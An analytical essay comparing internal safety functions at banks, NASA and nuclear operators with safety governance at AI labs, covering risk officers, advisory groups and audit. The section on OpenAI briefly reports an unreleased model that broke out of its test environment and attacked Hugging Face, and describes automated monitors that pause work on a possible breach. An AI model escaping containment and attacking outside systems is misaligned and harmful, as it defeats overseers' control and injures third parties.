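# Internal safety functions in banking, spaceflight and nuclear power as precedents for AI labs

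## What an internal safety function is and how three industries came to have one

An internal safety function is the group of people inside an organisation whose assigned job is to find, report and object to dangers that its main work creates. Banks have risk departments, nuclear operators have quality assurance and safety engineering groups, and NASA, the US space agency, has offices for safety, reliability and quality assurance. Companies that build advanced AI models now employ people in similar jobs. The older industries have decades of experience of what happens when such people get in the way of a launch, a loan or a production target.

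Much of that experience is discouraging. NASA had safety offices and written procedures when it lost the space shuttle Challenger and its crew in 1986. The American investment bank Lehman Brothers had a chief risk officer (CRO), the executive who oversees risk across the whole bank, and the large British bank HBOS had risk staff and risk policies. Both banks failed in 2008. Such functions may do very little, or these particular ones may have lacked something that better ones would have. It is hard to tell which while people use "safety function" for several jobs with very different powers.

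### Four jobs in one

Suppose a ferry company employs a safety officer. She notices seawater behind a boat's bow door, which means she has found a hazard. She then advises the operations director to replace the door seal, but the director may ignore her. If company rules forbid a boat to leave without her signature, she also approves or blocks departures, and her power to withhold the signature is a veto. Later she audits the crews by going through the logbooks to see whether they did the door checks they signed for.

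These jobs conflict when one person does them all. An officer who approved a door in October has a reason to avoid finding out in April that it was unsound, and crews have less reason to tell her about the puddle if they expect her to cancel the sailing.

A safety officer's reporting line consists of the people who appoint, pay and instruct her and who can remove her. If the operations director does all of this, and the director's bonus depends on punctual sailings, she lacks independence, meaning freedom from control by the people whose cost, schedule or profit would suffer from a safety objection. Independence doesn't give her a veto, so the boat can still leave over her objection. If she has a veto but no independence, she can stop a sailing but will probably lose her job for it.

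When the director rejects her advice, she can escalate the disagreement, taking it to the chief executive and then to the board. This works only if they can respond before the decision takes effect, and a board committee that meets every three months cannot settle a dispute about a boat that sails at six. For that reason the company might also set a risk limit, a threshold fixed in advance that restricts what management may do, such as "no sailings in waves above 2.5 metres". A limit is useful because it is chosen in calm weather, and that benefit is lost if the operations director can raise it to three metres on the morning of a storm.

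### The three lines of defence

Large companies commonly divide these jobs according to a scheme called the three lines of defence. They usually refer to the version that the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, published in 2013 and revised in 2020. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) describes its parts. The first line provides the product and manages the risks that come with it. On the ferries, this is the captains and the operations director. The second line, here the safety officer, provides expertise on risk and monitors and challenges the first line. Both lines belong to management. The third line is internal audit, which reports to the board. An auditor who neither sails the boats nor advises on them checks both the captains' door inspections and the safety officer's reviews. Port inspectors and other outsiders are outside all three lines.

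Nobody is sure where the model came from. Schuett mentions theories that it began in the military, in sport or in quality control, and says it was probably first mentioned explicitly in 2003, in either a report by Britain's financial regulator or a paper by Roman Kräussl. It became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–08, when bank supervisors started to recommend it. In a 2021 survey of 415 chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88 percent said they had implemented it, including 96 percent of those at financial institutions. In an earlier survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, the figure was 75 percent, but this overstates adoption because the survey excluded people who had never heard of the model.

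The scheme's popularity is weak evidence that it works, and Schuett found no high-quality study showing that it reduces risk. The closest evidence covers only internal audit. One survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited ones, but the sample was small and the survey measured only perceived risk.

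The objections are specific. People in the first line often earn more by taking the risk than by avoiding it. Second-line staff work close to the profit-seekers and can absorb their outlook. They may also lack the skill to challenge the first line, or not realise that they see only what it chooses to show them. Several layers of checking can leave everyone assuming that somebody else is in charge. Schuett treats these as faults to repair, and argues that a company should ask how to implement the model well instead of whether it works in general. That may be right, but it makes the model hard to refute, since its defenders can blame any failure on poor implementation.

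### Nuclear power

American nuclear operators acquired their safety function largely through an argument over building permits. In the mid-1960s no federal rule required a utility to have a quality assurance programme, a planned set of checks giving confidence that a component will work in service. In October 1966 the Fermi 1 reactor suffered a partial meltdown, and in January 1967 a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test of NASA's Apollo 1 capsule. According to CER Corporation's *History of 10CFR50, Appendix B* (1993), the fire alerted the Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed reactors, to the possibility of a similar disaster. In September 1967 the members of its licensing boards asked for criteria for judging a utility's programme.

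A year later there were still no quality assurance criteria. At a hearing in September 1968 on the planned Zion plant in Illinois, licensing board member John Buck told the utility, Commonwealth Edison, that when he visited another of its construction sites, the forms had given way and wet concrete had poured over the workmen. His colleague Steward Forbes described the utility's way of deciding which faults mattered as "essentially a 'trust me' type of program". Commonwealth Edison had no quality assurance department to send to the hearing, and it did not get its permit there. A week later, the Atomic Energy Commission's staff had a first draft of the criteria.

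The finished rule, *Appendix B to Part 50* of the federal energy regulations, came out on 27 June 1970 with eighteen criteria and was still in force in August 2026. By CER Corporation's count, about 38 percent of its requirements came from a standard for the government's own development and test reactors, 29 percent from a military purchasing specification and 8 percent from NASA. CER compared plants from before and after the rule and credited it with a significant improvement, though the later builders could also learn from their predecessors' mistakes.

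Appendix B required the people who verified work to be independent of the people who did it, but people soon disputed what that meant. In 1973 an appeal board objected that quality control staff at two construction sites, LaSalle and Midland, reported to the construction superintendent. The regulators amended the rule in 1975, and in CER's reading the new wording seemed to legitimise the arrangement. Bill Morrison, the principal author of the original rule, also wrote the amendment. He wanted less separation between checkers and builders because he thought it could make it harder for them to talk about problems. This is a serious argument, and it recurs in every industry that has tried to keep its safety staff separate.

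The partial core melt at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in March 1979, shifted attention from building nuclear plants to running them. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island recommended that every nuclear power company have a separate safety group reporting to high-level management. The group would regularly evaluate procedures and operations and assess the quality assurance programme. The commission warned that meeting government requirements does not guarantee safety, and suggested that the industry's new Institute of Nuclear Power Operations might set standards and evaluate plants independently.

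The operating rules at the Seabrook plant provided for an Independent Safety Engineering Group (ISEG) of at least five full-time engineers on site, who reviewed plant activities to find hazards and made detailed recommendations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over licensing in 1975, added quality assurance requirements for new plants in 1982. These were 149 words long and were not part of Appendix B, and CER Corporation reports that the industry essentially ignored them. By 1993 utilities were dismantling their quality assurance departments and returning inspection to the departments that did the work, with the regulator's consent.

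### NASA

NASA divided the function among three groups. Safety staff analysed hazards and planned how to prevent accidents. Reliability staff assessed whether components would perform as planned and how serious each failure would be. Quality assurance staff set up inspections and tracked problems. *The Silent Safety Program*, the chapter on NASA's safety organisation in the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, describes these groups as extensive and deliberately overlapping during the Apollo moon programme. After the Apollo 1 fire, Congress added an outside body, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which could review and advise but had no veto. It had at most nine members, up to four of them from NASA.

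NASA's safety function declined after the shuttle's early success. After four test flights NASA declared the shuttle "operational" in 1982, and managers apparently concluded that routine flights needed less checking. Safety offices at headquarters and at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the booster rockets, lost staff or were reorganised as flights became more frequent. A separate panel on crew safety had met 24 times between 1974 and 1978, but it lapsed around 1980, and its successor did not take over its members or its work. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA's chief engineer, who had overall responsibility for the safety function, had a staff of twenty. One of them spent a quarter of the working week on the shuttle's maintainability, reliability and quality assurance, and another spent a tenth.

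### Banks

The chief risk officer is a newer role. James Lam took the title in 1993 at GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, and *Organizational responses to risk* (Power, 2005) reports wide agreement that he was the first to hold it. The role was modeled on the chief information officer, an executive who looks after one subject across a whole company. Around the turn of the century, regulators introduced new policies to control bank risk-taking, and many banks appointed chief risk officers (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017, *The Hazards of Expert Control*).

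The new officers could do much more at some banks than at others. For *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, Mikes surveyed and interviewed risk officers at fifteen large international banks between June 2006 and June 2007, just before the credit crisis. Some of their departments concentrated on satisfying regulators and some on building mathematical models of risk. In others, the chief risk officer was an experienced adviser who challenged business plans, or used risk-adjusted measures of profit to influence where the bank put its capital. Eight of the fifteen said they were highly involved in strategy. In Mikes's view, an officer who relies on the rulebook loses credibility with the business, while one who becomes the business's adviser may police it less well.

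*Spotlight on Risk Role's Clout, Influence*, an American Banker article from about the same time, reported that CROs' authority varied from bank to bank and that a CRO without the chief executive's explicit support could do little to control risk.

After banks suffered losses, in 2008 Morgan Stanley brought in a new chief risk officer (CRO) and HSBC created a post for one, according to the trade magazine article *Reporting for duty*. The Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, and the rules made under it turned the custom into a legal requirement. Originally, publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets needed a risk committee of the board, and those with at least $50 billion also needed a CRO, according to *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*.

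The Federal Reserve's *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023) sets out the duties of the chief risk officer (CRO) at bank holding companies with $100 billion or more in assets. The CRO oversees how the company sets risk limits across its business and monitors compliance with them, and reports deficiencies and emerging risks to the risk committee. The CRO reports directly to that committee and the chief executive, and the company must keep the CRO's pay consistent with an objective assessment of risk. The listed duties include no express power to stop a transaction. A legal duty to have a CRO also does not ensure that the post is filled. Silicon Valley Bank, with $212 billion in assets, had no CRO for much of 2022, Banking Dive reports, and it collapsed in March 2023.

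### Effective and ceremonial functions

Five failures in these industries show what can go wrong despite all this machinery.

- Challenger, 1986: NASA launched in cold weather after engineers at the booster's manufacturer had argued against it, a joint in the booster leaked hot gas, and seven astronauts died.
- Columbia, 2003: foam struck the shuttle's wing during launch, managers did not pursue engineers' requests for pictures of the damage, and the shuttle broke up on its return with seven people aboard.
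- Lehman Brothers, 2008: executives raised and exceeded the bank's own risk limits to expand in property and takeover lending, and losses there helped to bankrupt it.
- HBOS, 2008: the bank needed rescuing after years of rapid, risky lending, and it had earlier dismissed a senior risk manager, Paul Moore, who said he had warned that it was growing too fast.
- Davis-Besse, 2002: workers at this Ohio nuclear plant found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid down to a thin inner lining, after years in which the operator had failed to clean and inspect it properly.

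One way to judge the safety function in any of these cases is to ask whether decisions would have been different without it. The function is effective if it sometimes changes them for the better. A ceremonial function exists on paper and follows its procedures but does not change decisions. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) raise the hypothesis that banks may appoint risk managers without real powers merely to satisfy supervisors, while trading desks and executives keep control.

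Nobody invited NASA's safety staff to the teleconference on the eve of the Challenger launch, so that evening's decision would fairly clearly have been the same if NASA had had no safety staff. But the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident thought that a properly working safety organisation, which NASA did not have, could have prevented the accident.

Most cases are harder, because nobody can observe the same decision twice. Suppose the ferry company's safety officer has not refused a sailing in five years. She may be there for show, or the captains may have stopped asking to sail in bad weather because they know she would refuse. Nobody could tell which from her record of refusals.

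## What safety staff at AI labs may decide today, and how far the comparison holds

Safety staff's formal powers are easier to check than their influence. AI labs set out most of these powers in a frontier safety framework, a published policy linking dangerous model capabilities to the safeguards the lab requires before training or use continues. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, labs generally intend to set up internal and external oversight of how they carry out these policies. That could mean a committee that gives advice or one that can stop a release, and OpenAI has both.

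### OpenAI

At OpenAI, the advisers are the Safety Advisory Group. Under the April 2025 version of the company's *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or a delegate appoints the group's members for a year at a time and picks its chair.

Before OpenAI releases a new frontier model, staff test it for dangerous ability in three areas, biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. If the model has crossed the "High" threshold, meaning it could significantly increase an existing danger of severe harm, the group also reviews a Safeguards Report, which covers how the harm could happen, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. OpenAI wants these proposals to be "as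 targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

All of this is advice. The chief executive or the delegate makes the final decision, accepts any remaining risk, and may decide without the group taking part. The group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". It makes the final decision only on whether the framework covers a particular model when that is unclear. On the ferries, the equivalent would be a safety officer who reads every inspection report and works for the operations director, but whose signature isn't required for a boat to sail.

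The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board has the power to stop a release. OpenAI created the committee in May 2024. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) stated that the committee could delay a release until the company had resolved its safety concerns.

The committee's position became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the agreement with California. Stanford law and business professor Robert Bartlett told KPBS (2025) that the nonprofit's committee would have the right to control safety procedures and halt the release of models. The campaign group Not For Private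 Gain (2026) gives most weight to another condition, that the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security.

Delaware also asked for some separation between the two boards. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, had to be off the company's board within a year. This is a low bar, since the rest of the committee can sit on both boards. Critics can still join the committee, though. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined in September 2026 and wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

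The weak point is the connection between the advisory group and the committee. The advisory group sends its recommendations to the executives, and the framework has no step for taking a rejected recommendation to the committee. The committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. But the committee's members have to know there is something to ask about, and the executives who made the decision are the people best placed to tell them.

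OpenAI's safety organisation changed several times during 2026. In July its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, and the company merged safety with research under a new vice president (Stan 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI denied this, saying that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to its new head of safety, Saachi Jain (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Both sides accept that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for the separate risks, but they disagree about whether that still amounts to a team.

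OpenAI did stop some training that same summer. One of its unreleased models had broken out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that another unreleased model, Astra, might have critical cyberattack capabilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI did not say who ordered the pause, so outsiders cannot tell whether safety staff brought it about or management would have done it anyway.

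OpenAI also introduced a monitoring rule that gives working-level staff more power to stop work than the Safety Advisory Group has. If automated monitors detect that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule applies to jobs already running and gives the teams no say over releases.

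OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's 2025 framework said the company expected to update the document before any model reached that threshold. Two weeks before the announcement, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

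### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic gives the job to a named officer. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which applied from May 2025 to February 2026, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive read staff reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then decided together whether the safeguards were good enough. Anthropic told its board about the decision before going ahead. The officer approved these decisions, whereas OpenAI's group only advises on them. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He had the standing and technical knowledge to refuse, but he also helped lead the work he would be refusing to approve.

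The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees outside Anthropic's management, elects a majority of the company's board (Fortune, October 2026). Version 3.2 of the policy, from April, gave the Trust some more specific powers. Anthropic must brief the trustees regularly, and they can request an outside review of its Risk Reports, which assess the risk from all its deployed models, and approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

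In one situation the trustees must approve the decision itself. Anthropic may argue that a model is acceptable partly because its marginal risk is low, meaning that it adds little to the existing danger from other companies' models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, both the board and the Trust then have to agree. Requiring a second approval here is sensible, because every lab can argue that its competitors are doing it anyway. But the whole arrangement depends on a policy that Anthropic (2026) calls voluntary, and the company issued four versions of it between February and May.

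Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025, staff draw up a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold, a test result suggesting that a dangerous capability may be close. "Appropriate" corporate bodies, such as the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and a Google compliance council, then review and approve the plan. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the lab, leads the AGI Safety Council. Approval is a stronger power than OpenAI's advisers have, but Google DeepMind has published little about how it chooses council members or what happens if a senior executive disagrees with them.

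| Body or officer | Who appoints | What they see | Power | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | Advises | Chief executive or delegate |
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Nonprofit's board | Reports it asks for | Can delay or halt a release | Nobody in management |
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer (policy of 2025) | The company | Capability and safeguards reports | Approves jointly with the chief executive | The board |
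| Anthropic: board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trust elects most of the board | Risk Reports, regular briefings for the Trust | Must approve if the case rests partly on marginal risk | Nobody in management |
| Google DeepMind: review councils (framework of 2025) | Not published | Response plans after an alert | Review and approve | Not published |

In all three labs, the people with a clear power to refuse are executives, company founders, part-time directors or trustees. None of the frameworks gives a veto over release to a full-time safety specialist who is independent of the people building the models.

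### What laws and promises require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, including the internal governance meant to implement it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, described the law's requirements to Fortune (2026) as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. His group accused OpenAI of failing to do even that when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Penalties could run into millions of dollars. A lab with a purely advisory safety group can comply with SB 53 by describing the group accurately, so the law is better at catching a company that ignores its safety function than one that built a weak function.

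The European Union has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's eighth commitment covers four responsibilities: overseeing severe risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that the management works. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains that the results of this last task must go to the board or an equivalent body, but the company may choose who provides the assurance.

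This is close to the three lines of defence. The code describes a model arrangement in which an executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors risk management and must not also run research or product development. In July, OpenAI created the post of vice president in charge of both safety and research. Whoever holds that post could not be this executive, though OpenAI might name somebody else.

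OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 gives the board of an Irish subsidiary oversight of the company's EU duties. For deployment decisions, it refers to the 2025 arrangement, in which the Safety Advisory Group advises and the chief executive decides. It is hard to see how the subsidiary's directors would stop the parent company from releasing a model, although they might refuse to offer it in Europe.

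Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump in September. To put it into practice, they have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so each company has to create its team before it knows what the team must be able to do. A company may find it easier to meet the December deadline by creating a new job title than by giving safety staff authority over a decision.

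### Schuett's organisation chart

Schuett has made the most detailed proposal for how a lab could borrow from older industries. In his sample chart, research and product teams are the first line, under a chief scientific officer and a chief technology officer. A risk management team under a chief risk officer forms the second line, alongside legal and compliance staff. A chief audit executive runs the third. The board has a risk committee and an audit committee.

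The head of alignment, whose staff try to make models behave as intended, appears in the first line with the other researchers. This may surprise people at AI labs, where "safety" often refers to that work. It belongs in the first line because somebody who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is building part of the product, as is an engineer who designs a ferry's bow door. The engineer may care a great deal about safety and still be the wrong person to judge whether her door is good enough. A lab could therefore employ hundreds of safety researchers and have almost nobody in the second line.

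By this standard, OpenAI's closest equivalent to a second line is its Safety Advisory Group, which is a cross-functional committee rather than a department. Schuett found in 2023 that, as far as public information showed, the medium-sized AI labs had not implemented the three lines at all.

Schuett (2023) makes the case for the third line, internal audit, in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. He argues that labs must invent some things, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, but that they share many organisational problems with other companies and should start with the solutions those companies use. An internal audit team independent of senior management could find safety practices that don't work, give directors an account of the risk that the executives had not prepared, and give employees somewhere to take their concerns.

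If OpenAI had such a team, the team could check whether the Safety Advisory Group received the complete Capabilities Report and had time to read it, and how often the chief executive went against the group's advice. It would not need to test a model's knowledge of pathogens again. It could then report to the Safety and Security Committee, which would close the gap between OpenAI's advisers and the committee without giving anybody a new veto. This is probably the strongest practical argument for Schuett's proposal.

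Schuett also lists the drawbacks: audits slow work down, senior management can capture the auditors, and an auditor who doesn't understand the subject will miss the problem. In his article on the three lines, he concedes that evidence from other industries might not apply to AI companies, because they concentrate on research and because a general-purpose technology poses broader risks than most products. Since there is little such evidence, his main argument is that AI companies would otherwise have to reinvent what others have already worked out.

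Gomez and colleagues examine how auditing could keep up with the technology. Major models appear about every 110 days, so an annual audit would miss three releases. They distinguish three types of audit: of a model, of the technical systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), and of governance (who decides and how people escalate disagreements). Model audits go out of date quickly because users find new ways around a model's safeguards. They say governance audits are cheaper and stay current longer because governance structures change infrequently.

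That last assumption looks doubtful after 2026. Within a few months OpenAI merged safety with research, redistributed the work of its catastrophic-risk team and began to rewrite its framework. An auditor who examined its governance in June would have had to repeat the work in September. Perhaps this was an unusual year, but frequent reorganisation is a reason to have somebody check that someone is still responsible for each duty.

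### Where the comparison holds

AI labs resemble the older industries most closely in that a few people decide whether to go ahead with something that could do great harm all at once. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to risks such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Ordinary software companies can usually release a product, watch what goes wrong and fix it, and the labs can do the same for most of what AI models do. They can't do so with a catastrophe of this size, which is why they have an interest in industries where safety staff must raise objections beforehand.

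AI labs also face a familiar pressure to go ahead. *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft test engineer who now works on AI risk standards, compares the race to train models with NASA's determination to keep up a rapid launch schedule. Safety measures at the labs use resources that product and research teams could put to immediate use. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors, and it says that securing its research systems caused "great cost and delays".

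Engineers at the company that made NASA's booster knew things about its joints that senior managers did not. AI safety staff make a similar claim about themselves. In October 2026, after OpenAI had fired them, three of them wrote that people in their job "see risks before anyone else" (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). They addressed the letter to the advisory group, the board's committee and the Mission Advisory Council.

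Many leaders of AI labs are researchers themselves, which weakens the parallel. Kaplan and Legg could follow a technical objection that might have baffled a bank's directors. This should make it easier to get a warning across, but it could also make the leaders more confident in overruling it, since they have their own opinion about the evidence and don't feel they need to defer to anyone.

### Where it strains

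Much of the disagreement about precedents concerns speed. *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that AI changes too fast for nuclear power to be a good model. A new AI model can make last quarter's risk assessment obsolete, while the technology in a nuclear plant changes little from year to year. The paper argues that finance is a better model because trading firms can lose millions in seconds and have had to organise themselves for that speed. Financial institutions make one person responsible for each type of risk, and these people meet regularly as a committee to compare threats.

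Since August, OpenAI has had separate leaders for separate risks. Whether they also act as a committee of risk owners depends on how they work together under the head of safety. Constantin complained that no single team had the whole picture any longer, which such a committee is supposed to prevent.

The argument for finance is right about how fast the technology changes, but that pace matters less to how a safety function should work. Reactor designs change slowly, yet a nuclear plant can go wrong in minutes, so its operators need the authority to shut it down without waiting for a meeting. NASA's failure to invite its safety staff to the teleconference before the Challenger launch had little to do with how fast boosters evolve, and a lab can learn from that mistake however often it releases a model. But a lab can't copy a slow industry's timetable, such as a review that takes a year.

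Banks also have an advantage over AI labs in that they can express most of their risks in money and have decades of prices and defaults to work from. Those figures misled many banks before 2008, but they still let a risk officer show that a trading desk had exceeded its limit. AI labs have no agreed unit for the danger from a model. A lab can count the hacking exercises a model completes, but it then has to judge what the count implies about attacks on real hospitals or power stations. OpenAI's framework calls for "holistic judgment" on whether a model has crossed a threshold. A safety officer who objects on the basis of judgment is easier to overrule than one who can show that a number is too high.

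NASA had this problem too, even though the shuttle was a physical machine with a flight record. *Reflections on safety* recalls the physicist Richard Feynman's finding that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at 1 in 100, a thousandfold difference. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or 1 in 67.5. AI labs have less to measure, but NASA is a useful precedent for what happens when the people who want to proceed also choose which estimate to believe.

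The harm also falls on different people than in banking. A bank's risk limit is roughly the amount its owners are prepared to lose, and although a large failure can hurt everybody else, the owners normally lose first. If a terrorist used an AI model to make a bioweapon, most of the victims would have no connection with the lab. AI Frontiers draws on environmental risk assessment to address this. Nuclear power seems at least as relevant, since people living near a plant bear much of the danger from an accident and did not agree to the operator's view of how much danger is tolerable.

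Regulators can withdraw a bank's or a reactor's licence, which helps a safety officer even when nobody mentions it. She can tell the chief executive that the regulator will close the company down if it goes ahead. An American AI lab needs no licence to train or release a model. SB 53 provides for fines, and the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand that a company withdraw a model from the European market, but neither can put a lab out of business the way losing a licence would. The attorneys general have unusual leverage over OpenAI because, unlike other labs, it has a nonprofit parent.

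This objection weakens the comparison with banks and nuclear operators but strengthens the one with NASA, because no outside regulator licensed the shuttle and the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel could only advise. NASA's record therefore shows how an internal safety function works when the organisation in effect regulates itself, and a lab that plans to rely on advice should find that record worrying.

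The last difference is when the danger begins. Rocket launches and bank loans have a moment of commitment that a safety officer can prepare for. AI labs built much of their safety process around a similar moment, the public release. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards for "High" models before deployment, but only "Critical" models also need them during development. The framework covers some powerful systems that OpenAI uses only internally, but the model that attacked Hugging Face was still in testing. Safety staff who do most of their work just before a release may not examine a model properly until after it has caused harm.

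The labs have started to respond. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and release. SB 53 requires large developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Outside checks were slower to follow. At the end of 2025, Gomez and colleagues found that these checks still largely did not cover internal use before release.

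Nuclear power may be the best precedent of the three here. A reactor is dangerous for as long as it runs, so a nuclear safety group has to keep working after the plant opens. A lab that followed the example of Seabrook's on-site safety engineers would place similar staff among its researchers while a model was still in training, and let them see the experiments as well as the final report.

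## Whether appointing a chief risk officer lowers risk

Putting safety engineers among a lab's researchers adds salaries and slows the work, so the lab would want to know whether they reduce risk. Of the three fields, only banking can provide useful statistics on this. Dozens of large banks organise their risk staff differently, and their share prices show every trading day how much investors think each has lost. There is only one NASA, and serious reactor accidents are too rare for comparing nuclear operators well.

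Four studies have used this variation, and their findings appear at first to contradict each other. Two found that banks with stronger or more independent risk officers fared better in the 2007–08 crisis. A third found that banks took up riskier products after appointing a chief risk officer, and the fourth found that a legal duty to appoint one made no detectable difference.

### An index of strong risk management

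Ellul and Yerramilli, in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 US bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks. They started with the 100 largest at the end of 2007 and kept those with publicly traded shares, which held 78 percent of the banking system's assets. From annual reports and other filings, they worked out how each company had organised its risk management in each year from 1994 to 2009. They turned the answers into a Risk Management Index with six components:

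- whether the bank had a CRO, or somebody with an equivalent job covering the whole company
- whether the CRO was an executive officer
- whether the CRO was among the five best-paid executives
- the CRO's pay, leaving out shares and options, as a fraction of the chief executive's total pay
- whether at least one independent director on the board committee overseeing risk had experience in banking or finance
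- whether that committee met more often during the year than the average for all the banks

Relative pay is meant to show how much the CRO matters inside the bank. But banks had to disclose the pay of only their five best-paid executives, and the CRO was one of them in a fifth of the observations. For the other CROs, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed pay just below the fifth-best-paid executive's. This assumption makes some minor CROs look more important than they were, which should make it harder to find a link between the index and risk.

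Ellul and Yerramilli combined the six components using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures as much as possible of the variation in all six. If banks that pay their CRO well also tend to make the CRO an executive officer, both features get a large weight. This avoids arbitrary judgments, such as counting a busy committee as much as a CRO among the top earners, which simply adding up the components would have required. However, a feature can get a large weight without doing anything to prevent losses.

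The paper's main measure of danger is tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over their worst 5 percent of trading days in a year, or about a dozen days. Across the sample, tail risk averaged 4.7 percent.

Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank's average index score for 2005 and 2006 with its results in the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. Tail risk was 10.64 percent lower at a bank whose score was one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between an average bank and one that outscores five in six of its peers. High-scoring banks also had fewer bad loans and higher profits. They warn against relying on the exact sizes of these effects, because a comparison between banks in a single crisis can't account for every other difference between them.

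They therefore repeated the analysis for 1995 to 2010. The same increase in the index was associated with tail risk 5.4 to 13.2 percent lower in the following year, with the larger figure coming from comparing each bank with itself as its score changed. For an average bank, this means losing 4.1 to 4.4 percent on a bad day instead of 4.7 percent, which is a useful improvement but a modest one for a bank in danger of collapse. The general pattern held when they added ten investment banks, including Lehman Brothers.

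One of their extra tests is more relevant to hiring a CRO. They replaced the index with two of its components, the CRO's relative pay and the quality of the board committee. Banks with relatively well-paid CROs made higher profits during the crisis, but lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better share returns went mainly with a better committee. When they compared each bank with itself over the longer period, neither component alone had a statistically significant link with tail risk, meaning one too strong to be easily explained by chance. The index result therefore partly reflects the role of directors and shouldn't be credited entirely to the CRO.

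It is also unclear how a strong risk function protected these banks. In an earlier draft of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) reported that banks with high scores in 2006 held fewer risky mortgage securities and traded fewer derivatives during the crisis. This could have explained the protection, since much of the trouble started with mortgage securities. In the final version, neither result was statistically significant once they adjusted more fully for the very largest banks' much greater holdings of both.

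### CROs who reported to the board

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, examined who the chief risk officer reported to. They collected data on 372 US banks for 2006, the last full year before the crisis, and measured shareholders' returns between July 2007 and December 2008. They had information on reporting lines for only 85 of the banks. These were mostly larger banks, and their shareholders lost 26 percent on average.

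After adjusting for size, capital, types of business and other features of the board, Aebi and colleagues found that returns were about 24 percentage points better at banks where the CRO reported directly to the board than at other banks, and about 28 points worse where the CRO reported to the chief executive. Profits followed the same pattern. They explain that a chief executive who wants growth may not give enough attention to a subordinate's worries about risk.

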